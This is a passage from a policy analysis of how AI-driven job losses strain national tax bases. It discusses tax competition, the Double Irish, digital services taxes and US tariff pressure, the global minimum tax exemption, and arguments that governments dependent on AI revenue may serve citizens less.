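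ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, considers the concern overstated. It argues that the tax base would shrink only if labour's share of income fell sharply and for many years, which it thinks highly unlikely because displaced workers will find other jobs. The example supports this logic, since if the worker moved to an equally well-paid job, the government would collect another $20,000 and be no worse off in any row.

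Past data also support ITIF's position. Bastani and Waldenström (2024), in *AI, Automation and Taxation*, show that labour's share was fairly stable in most OECD countries between 1995 and 2021, although it fell in the United States. But those years came before generative AI, and a country's labour share could stay stable while more of its profits went abroad. The six scenarios are most useful for testing whether a budget could cope with lasting job losses, and they do not show how likely such losses are.

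Wossnig's simulation follows households, companies, a government and the rest of the world, and varies the share of AI intellectual property that foreigners own. When the owners are domestic, as in the United States, the profits stay in the country, and the main problem is inequality, which progressive taxes and wealth taxes can reduce. Much of the profit leaves as licence fees when the owners are foreign, as in Britain, and the British government cannot levy a wealth tax on owners who live in California.

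In the simulation, taxes on corporate profits, robots, computing power and tokens largely miss the fees paid to foreign AI companies. A country that imports AI can tax these fees through a digital services tax or by withholding part of each payment that goes abroad. Wossnig calls such taxes source-based because they apply in the country the payment comes from. They work much like destination-based taxes because the buyer is in that same country, though the foreign company may raise its prices.

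In the model, foreign AI owners collect about an eighth of the host country's output, which for Britain would be roughly £375 billion a year, far more than British customers pay for AI today. They reinvest some of it and end up with about 70% of the country's capital. Wossnig regards an eighth as a cautious assumption, because AI companies could gain more power to raise prices. But competition between suppliers and free models could also push the share well below an eighth. His finding about which taxes reach foreign profits is more convincing than his estimate of how large those profits would be.

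Owner and importer countries therefore have different interests. In the two-country game, both countries gain if both tax. But when an importer taxes foreign AI companies, much of its gain may be the owner country's loss, so the owner has little reason to agree to the tax.

### When countries start at different times

Even governments that want the same tax are unlikely to adopt it at the same time, because some will recognise AI job losses later than others. The effect of this delay depends on whether companies that leave the first countries to adopt the tax later return.

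Suppose the other benefits are worth 0.2, and B introduces the tax two years after A. The table shows each country's total over ten years.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Both start at once | 100 | 100 |
| B starts two years late and companies return to A | 76 | 96 |
| B starts two years late and companies stay in B | −20 | 192 |
| B starts two years late with a destination-based tax | 100 | 80 |

If companies return, A loses 2 a year for two years and then collects 10 a year. Going first is still much better for A than never having the tax, and B gains nothing by being late. But if B never followed, A would lose 20 over the ten years, so A's decision depends on how confident it is that B will follow.

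If companies stay in B, A keeps losing 2 a year even after B adopts the tax, while B collects 22 a year from its own companies and A's former ones. Each country then wants the other to adopt the tax first, so both may wait indefinitely. Data centres and specialist teams can be costly to move back, so this version may fit some AI investment better than the one in which companies return. With a destination-based tax, a country that delays loses money but costs the other country nothing.

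A country could avoid going first by passing a law that takes effect only once enough other countries have passed the same law. But governments can use such conditions to avoid acting, as happened with the 48-hour week in the 1920s. Latecomers gain less from delay if countries agree on a fixed starting date in advance.

### The case for acting separately

Coordination also has a drawback. Nobody yet knows which policies will help displaced workers most, and countries that all adopt the same policy would learn less about the alternatives. Weinzierl doubts that a universal basic income would serve these workers well, but writes that its full effects may be impossible to know until somebody tries one. He suggests that governments might instead subsidise work, including meaningful work that pays little today. If one country tried a basic income and another tried wage subsidies, both could learn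 from the results.

Suppose there are two such policies, each with a 60% chance of working. In each period, a country gains 10 from a policy that works and loses 10 from one that fails. One period is long enough to find out whether a policy works. The table shows the expected total for two countries over two periods.

| Approach | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Both adopt the same policy and cannot drop it | 8 |
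| One tries a policy and the other copies it if it works | 14 |
| Both adopt the same policy and drop it if it fails | 16 |
| Each tries a different policy, then both use one that works | 20.8 |

The two countries do best when they try different policies, because there is an 84% chance that at least one works if the policies fail independently. A binding common policy does worst, since there is a 40% chance that it fails and both countries are stuck with it. A treaty that countries are tempted to break needs to be hard to leave, but that also makes its mistakes last longer. Review dates can help, as can setting a minimum and leaving the rest to each country.

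A rule that countries adopt together could well be wrong. If France's sudden 40-hour week failed in the 1930s mainly because skilled workers were scarce, a treaty imposing it everywhere would have spread the damage. By Korinek and Lockwood's reasoning, a treaty to tax computing power now would discourage useful investment in every country that signed it. Wossnig's results suggest that a rule that suits countries that import AI would not suit those that own it.

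Wilson also describes a more favourable view of tax competition, which began with the economist Charles Tiebout in 1956. In Tiebout's model, people choose where to live according to the taxes and services on offer, and governments must provide good value to keep them. Later economists extended the idea to companies, which in their models pay for exactly the public services they use. On this view, competition does not stop a country from charging a data centre for its share of a new power line.

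Unlike public services, support for people who have lost their jobs gives a company little direct benefit. If the company can avoid paying for this support by moving, competition between countries makes it harder to finance. Wilson notes that governments may also cut welfare payments to avoid attracting poor households. Tiebout's argument therefore gives more reason to let countries compete over permits and public services than over the taxes that pay for redistribution.

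Countries can learn most from trials of policies that do not cause companies to move, such as retraining and job-search help. These trials can still take years to evaluate, and differences between countries can obscure the results. A trial of a tax on companies that can easily move abroad can be misleading. If one country taxes robots and factories leave, the result does not show what would happen if every country taxed them. If a country cuts its taxes and attracts data centres, its policy looks successful, but other countries that copy it may only take the same data centres from one another.

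## How firms and powerful states use differences between countries

The companies best able to move in response to a tax, as companies do in the models, have often moved only the ownership of their technology and left their staff and customers where they were. These arrangements are the strongest evidence that firms profit from mismatched national rules, because court rulings and company accounts document them in detail.

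### The Double Irish

The best-known tax structure used two Irish companies and a difference between Irish and American law. American law treated a company as belonging to the country where it was registered, while Irish law went by where its directors managed it. The United States therefore treated a company registered in Ireland but managed from Bermuda as Irish, while Ireland treated it as Bermudian, and Bermuda did not tax profits.

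Google's version worked like this:

1. The American parent gave the Bermuda-managed company the rights to its technology in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, in return for a share of the development costs.
2. A second Irish company, with thousands of staff in Dublin, sold advertising to customers in those regions.
3. The Dublin company paid most of its income to the Bermuda-managed company as royalties. The money went through a Dutch company with no staff, which avoided an Irish tax on royalties.
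4. The US government did not tax the profits until Google brought them home.

Suppose a German shop buys €100 of advertising from the Dublin company. The company spends €25 on staff and other costs and pays €70 in royalties, which leaves €5 of profit for Ireland to tax.

| Treatment of the €75 left after costs | Tax |
|---|---|
| Germany taxes all of it at 30% | €22.50 |
| Ireland taxes all of it at 12.5% | €9.38 |
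| Double Irish | €0.63 |

Google legally moved €19.9 billion to Bermuda through a Dutch company in 2017. After pressure from the European Union and the United States, Ireland closed this arrangement to new companies in 2015 and to existing ones at the end of 2020. Congress imposed a one-time tax of up to 15.5% on profits that American companies had built up abroad, so the US government eventually collected some tax. The countries where the customers lived got no share of it.

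### How much profit companies shift

In 2015 the OECD estimated that profit shifting cost governments between $100 billion and $240 billion a year, or 4% to 10% of corporate tax revenue. The economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman later estimated that multinationals moved 36% of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015. The EU Tax Observatory put the figure at about 35%, or $1 trillion, for 2022. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* wrongly gives the figure as around 40% of all corporate profits, but the estimate covers only what multinationals earn outside their home countries.

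Economists dispute these numbers. Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson showed that researchers using American data had often counted the same profit twice. If an Irish subsidiary owns a Bermudian one that earns $100, the data can show $100 in each place. Correcting this cut one estimate of lost US revenue from 30–45% of corporate tax receipts to 4–8%.

Tørsløv and his co-authors used a method less prone to double counting. They compared profits per dollar of wages at foreign-owned and local firms in each tax haven, and treated the foreign firms' excess profits as shifted. But some of that excess may come from real activity, such as making patented drugs in Irish factories. The evidence that companies shift profits is very strong, but the amount is uncertain by a factor of several.

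Governments have narrowed the gap since the Double Irish. According to Windfall Trust, Apple and Google now each pay about 15.6% of their profits in tax worldwide. Google pays over 80% of its corporate taxes in the United States, where it earns less than half its revenue. An AI company could assign its models to a subsidiary as easily as Google assigned its search technology, although one that is still losing money has no profits to shift.

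### Digital services taxes and tariff threats

Some governments responded with digital services taxes (DSTs), which take a small percentage of the revenue that large technology companies earn from a country's users. France introduced a 3% tax in 2019, and other European countries followed (Accounting Today, *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*). Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025) lists rates of 2% in Britain, 3% in Spain and 7.5% in Turkey.

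The United States objected that high revenue thresholds made these taxes fall mainly on American companies. Taxing revenue instead of profit also places a heavier burden on companies with low margins. A 3% tax takes 10% of the profit of a company with a 30% margin, but 30% of the profit of one with a 10% margin, and a company making a loss still has to pay.

In December 2019 the Office of the US Trade Representative found the French tax "unreasonable or discriminatory". It reached similar findings on six more countries in January 2021 and threatened tariffs. That autumn the United States reached a joint compromise with Austria, France, Italy, Spain and Britain, then separate ones with Turkey and India, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The five European countries could keep their taxes until a worldwide agreement gave the countries where customers live a share of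 the largest companies' profits. That agreement stalled, and President Trump withdrew American support for the whole tax deal in January 2025.

Canada announced a 3% digital services tax in 2020 and passed it in 2024. The first payments, which covered several years, were due on 30 June 2025. Wealth Professional's *Hours before the first payments, Canada "caved" on the digital services tax* puts them at US$2.7 billion. Trump broke off trade talks a few days before the deadline, and on 29 June Canada announced that it would repeal the tax. The government said the repeal would support talks aimed at a deal by 21 July (Department of Finance Canada, *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations*, 2025).

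The payments were worth less than 1% of what Canada sells to the United States in a year, so even a small tariff could have cost Canadians more than the tax brought in. Geist (2025), in *Canadian Government Caves on Digital Services Tax*, criticises the government for dismissing warnings of retaliation for years. The concession restarted the talks, but the two countries had not reached a deal by 21 July, and on 1 August the United States raised its tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35%. Canada still completed the repeal in March 2026. Under the Government of Canada's *Budget 2025 Implementation Act, No. 1* (2026), companies that had already paid the tax receive refunds with interest.

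### One government at a time

Canada was one of many governments that backed away from taxing digital companies. In *Is US Pressure Against Foreign Digital Policy Working?*, Giardini (2025) counts seven trade deals in which governments promised not to impose a digital services tax, including those with Malaysia, Thailand and Ecuador. Pakistan suspended its tax on foreign digital firms, and India removed a 6% levy on online advertising. New developments in direct taxes on digital companies fell by more than half in the eight months after Trump ordered a review of such policies in February 2025.

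Giardini does not claim that American pressure caused all this. India, for example, had already dropped a related levy in 2024. But the Canadian government said openly that it was giving up its tax for the sake of the trade talks.

A dominant state gains by dealing with countries separately. Suppose ten countries have digital taxes that each cost American companies $0.5 billion a year, and that punishing one country with tariffs costs Americans $2 billion in higher prices. If punishing the first country persuades it and four others to drop their taxes, the United States saves $2.5 billion, a net gain of $0.5 billion. If all ten agree beforehand to keep their taxes whatever happens, punishing them all costs $20 billion and can save at most $5 billion.

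Some of the deals make that kind of agreement harder to reach. Giardini notes that Malaysia and Cambodia promised to consult the United States before signing digital trade agreements with other countries if those agreements would jeopardise essential American interests. They also got little security in return. *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), by the technology lobby group CCIA, shows that most of the ten binding agreements leave either side free to impose further tariffs.

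The wording of the promises could also cover taxes on AI. KPMG's *Trade agreements with Cambodia, Malaysia, and Thailand include commitments to refrain* (2025) reports that Cambodia and Malaysia agreed not to impose digital services taxes "or similar taxes" that discriminate against American companies "in law or in fact". If American companies supplied most of a country's AI, the United States could argue that a token tax broke this promise even if the tax applied to every supplier. A general sales tax would be much harder to challenge.

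American pressure has not worked everywhere. Britain kept its digital services tax (DST) in its 2025 deal with the United States, although Trump again threatened it with a "big tariff" in April 2026 (Lacey, 2026, *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*). In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the "reciprocal" tariffs that had given the United States much of its leverage. In June Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a DST, even one with a signed trade deal, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (Stan, 2026) reports that the threat came a day after the EU ratified its own deal, and that the EU did not give way. Trump complained that several European countries were close to introducing new taxes, which suggests that his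 earlier threats had not deterred them.

### The American exemption from the minimum tax

The United States also won a change to the global minimum tax, which it negotiated with many governments at once. The tax applies to groups with annual revenue above €750 million. If a group pays less than 15% in some country, three sets of governments can claim the difference in turn:

- the country where the group records the profit, through a domestic top-up tax
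- the country where the parent company is based
- other countries where the group operates

In June 2025 the US Congress was considering higher taxes on investors from countries whose taxes it thought unfair. The G7 agreed to exempt American groups from the second and third claims, and Congress dropped the plan. In January 2026 the 147 members of the OECD's negotiating forum adopted the exemption. Other countries can apply for the same treatment, but so far only the United States qualifies.

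Countries can still collect domestic top-up taxes from American companies under the global minimum tax, according to Milin and Georges in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*. Windfall Trust therefore overstates the change when it describes the tax as going ahead without American multinationals. Ireland expects €5 billion from the 15% rate in 2027 (The Irish Times, *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2026), or about €900 for each person in the country.

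The exemption matters most where a haven has no top-up tax. Milin and Georges give the example of a company that earns $100 in each of two countries, paying $20 in tax in the first and nothing in the second. The global rules apply a 15% minimum to each country separately, so the company owes another $15 for the second. The American system applies its minimum to the combined profits, so tax paid in one country reduces what the company owes on profits in a haven. Even with the same 15% minimum, the company would owe only $10 more, because it has already paid $20 on its $200 of profit.

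Milin and Georges call the arrangement a setback, but prefer it to abandoning the minimum tax or facing American retaliation. Governments will review it by 2029. With or without it, the minimum tax does little to help a country whose workers lose their jobs to foreign AI. If a German firm replaces clerks with software from a supplier that records its profits in Dublin, the top-up tax goes to Ireland.

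### Data centres, dismissals and lobbying

Governments already compete for data centres. Virginia's legislative auditors reported in 2024 that the state had given up $928 million in one year by exempting data-centre equipment from sales tax, and that a typical large data centre employed about 50 people once it was running. In 2019 the auditors had estimated that 90% of the investment by companies using the exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. The exemption therefore probably works for Virginia, but much of the investment it attracts would otherwise have gone to another state.

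India's 2026 budget made a similar offer to companies from any foreign country. It proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for those that serve customers abroad from Indian data centres. India is giving up revenue from activity that could go elsewhere, but it can still tax domestic sales because the companies must sell to Indian customers through an Indian company.

It is harder to show that companies move work to places with weaker dismissal rules. In 1993 Hoover closed a factory near Dijon, cutting about 600 jobs, and moved the work to Scotland, where the workforce had accepted less favourable terms. But labour was also cheaper in Scotland, so dismissal law was at most part of the reason. Gerda Dewit, Holger Görg and Catia Montagna studied OECD countries and found that strict dismissal rules at home tend to discourage companies from investing abroad, perhaps because leaving means paying for dismissals.

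Differences in national dismissal rules affect when workers lose their jobs. After Google announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023, many American employees lost access to their accounts within hours, while talks with staff representatives in France and Germany went on for months. A company could also replace people with AI first in the countries where dismissal is quickest. Testing this would require employment records from the same company in several countries and the dates when each office adopted AI.

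AI companies cite foreign rivals when they lobby. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the US government that China was catching up, and asked it to override state AI laws and protect the use of copyrighted material for training. That July the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the EU to delay parts of its AI Act for two years, citing Europe's competitiveness. The European Commission proposed a delay in November, partly for other reasons, such as unfinished technical standards. Neither campaign concerned job losses, so they show only that companies use this argument. Companies could also use it against an automation tax.

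Governments can hold back from taxing foreign companies even before anyone lobbies them. Otto writes in *The government must act now to ensure the AI transition benefits everybody* that some American companies automating British jobs pay very little tax in Britain, and that taxing them more would risk damaging relations with the United States.

### When governments depend on AI revenue

Two works from 2025 argue that AI could give companies much deeper influence. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues, argues that economies and states serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI meets these needs instead, economies and states will have less reason to serve people, even if no AI system ever rebels. *The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI with oil. Rulers who live off oil can neglect their citizens'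 education and health because their income does not depend on those citizens.

Part of the argument is that a government has less bargaining power when its tax revenue comes from a few companies, because each can threaten to leave. If 10 million workers each pay $10,000 in tax, the government collects $100 billion, and losing one worker would cost it only $10,000. If the same revenue came from five AI companies paying $20 billion each, losing one would cost it a fifth of the total.

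| Premise | Observed or conjectured? |
|---|---|
| Governments rely heavily on taxing work | Observed: nearly half of revenue in developed countries |
| AI will replace most of that work | Conjectured |
| A few AI companies will provide the revenue instead | Conjectured, though technology profits are already concentrated |
| Governments that need people less will serve them less | Partly observed in oil states, but disputed |
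| Elections, courts and protest will not prevent this | Conjectured |

The American think tank ITIF rejects the second premise because it expects displaced workers to find other jobs. Political scientists dispute the fourth. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that growing dependence on oil did not make them more authoritarian. Michael Ross replied that oil did have this effect after the 1970s, when governments took control of oil profits from foreign companies. The economists Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik found that natural resources held back growth mainly in countries with weak institutions. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one.

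Drago and Laine accept that strong institutions can break the pattern. They could also answer that Norway still needed its people to work, while a country with very capable AI might not. That is fair, but it would make the argument depend even more on the second premise.

Irwin and colleagues overstate the comparison with oil when they write that most people in states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both are high-income countries that have spent heavily on their citizens. Their people lack political power more than money, which is closer to the outcome these arguments imply for AI.

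Ireland is a milder and better-documented case. Ten companies, most of them American, pay more than half of its corporation tax. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion from Apple, which had assigned most of its European profits to a head office that existed only on paper. Ireland challenged the order in court and lost in 2024. The government said it was defending the integrity of its tax system, but it also had reason to reassure other companies. Still, Irish voters can remove their government, which has spent much of the corporation tax revenue on public services. Relying on a few taxpayers seems to have affected Irish tax policy without making the government indifferent to its people.

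The choice of tax therefore affects who has influence over a government, as well as how much revenue it raises. A government that relies on taxing the profits of five AI companies has to worry about each of them, while one that taxes household spending still depends on millions of people having money to spend.

### Limits on that power

Companies and dominant states also need things that other governments control, most importantly access to customers. The United States has less leverage over a country that sells it less, which may help explain why Britain kept its digital tax and Canada did not. Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, while Britain sends about a sixth.

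Governments of large markets can also set rules that companies follow everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". When the EU required a common charging port, Apple changed the iPhone worldwide, because making two versions would have cost more. The effect is strongest for products that are expensive to vary between countries. A company can easily give French staff more notice than American staff, so strict European dismissal rules are unlikely to spread in the same way.

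Data centres need land, power and permits, which gives host governments leverage. In Ireland, data centres use more than a fifth of the country's electricity, and from 2021 the grid operator largely stopped connecting new ones around Dublin. A government that can refuse a connection can also charge for it or attach conditions. Its position is strongest once a company has built, because the buildings cannot move, but the company can still take its next project elsewhere.

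A single regulator can make a company change its service. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and age checks. These changes cost little, but a company facing a heavy tax in a small market might prefer to leave, and the users who relied on its product would then blame their own government.

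### Which remedy closes which gap

| Remedy | Gap it closes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data | Countries recognise job losses at different times | Nobody has to act on the data |
| Agreed triggers | Governments wait for one another | Governments may dispute or change the measure |
| Minimum standards | Firms move to the weakest rules | A powerful country may win an exemption |
| Destination-based taxes | Firms move profits or computing | Tariff retaliation |
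| Progressive global corporate tax | The largest firms pay low rates | Needs the United States |

Sharing data costs the least and lets governments agree in advance when to act. For example, they could agree to open retraining schemes once young people's employment in AI-exposed occupations had lagged 10% behind their employment in other occupations for a year. The Stanford payroll study puts the American gap at 19%, so the United States would already have to act. Most countries could not tell whether they had reached the threshold, because they do not publish comparable figures.

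Minimum standards suit dismissal rules and benefits because these have no equivalent of taxing the buyer. Much of the global minimum tax remains in force despite the exemption for American firms, since domestic top-up taxes still apply to them. Minimum notice periods or severance pay would similarly work best if each country enforced them on every employer within its borders.

The DST cases show that adopting a destination-based tax alone is risky when the taxed companies' home government objects. Korinek and Lockwood call international coordination "crucial" and suggest that leading AI nations could promote common rules for digital taxes, according to Global Government Forum's *AI’s displacement of workers necessitates ‘ambitious fiscal innovation’, says US think tank* (2026). So far, the United States has used its position mainly to stop such taxes.

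Windfall Trust proposes going further, with a worldwide tax rate that rises for the most profitable companies. The proposal would build on the two parts of the OECD's tax deal. The stalled part would let the countries where customers live tax a quarter of the largest companies' profits above a 10% margin. Suppose a company has sales of $100 billion and profits of $30 billion, and a country accounts for a tenth of its sales. The country could tax $500 million of profit, which would bring in $125 million at a 25% rate. A 3% digital services tax on the company's sales there would bring in $300 million, which helps explain why governments are reluctant to give up their own taxes.

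Windfall Trust suggests raising the share from a quarter to as much as a half, which would double the country's revenue to $250 million. It also suggests raising the minimum rate, perhaps to 25%, which it roughly estimates would bring in at least $400 billion a year worldwide. Companies might split themselves up to stay below the thresholds, and Windfall Trust concedes that the plan is unrealistic while the United States opposes it. Some governments have turned to the United Nations instead. Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations* reports support for making countries renegotiate their tax treaties to fit a new UN convention, but the United States walked out of the talks on that convention in 2025.

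Irwin and colleagues suggest that a regional coalition could introduce a token tax together, because a large group is harder to threaten than one country. Its members would also need to agree in advance how to respond to tariffs. Since 2023, EU law has allowed the bloc to restrict trade, investment and public contracts when another country uses economic pressure to change the EU's policies. The EU did not use this power during the 2025 tariff talks, partly because member states disagreed about how much retaliation they could afford.
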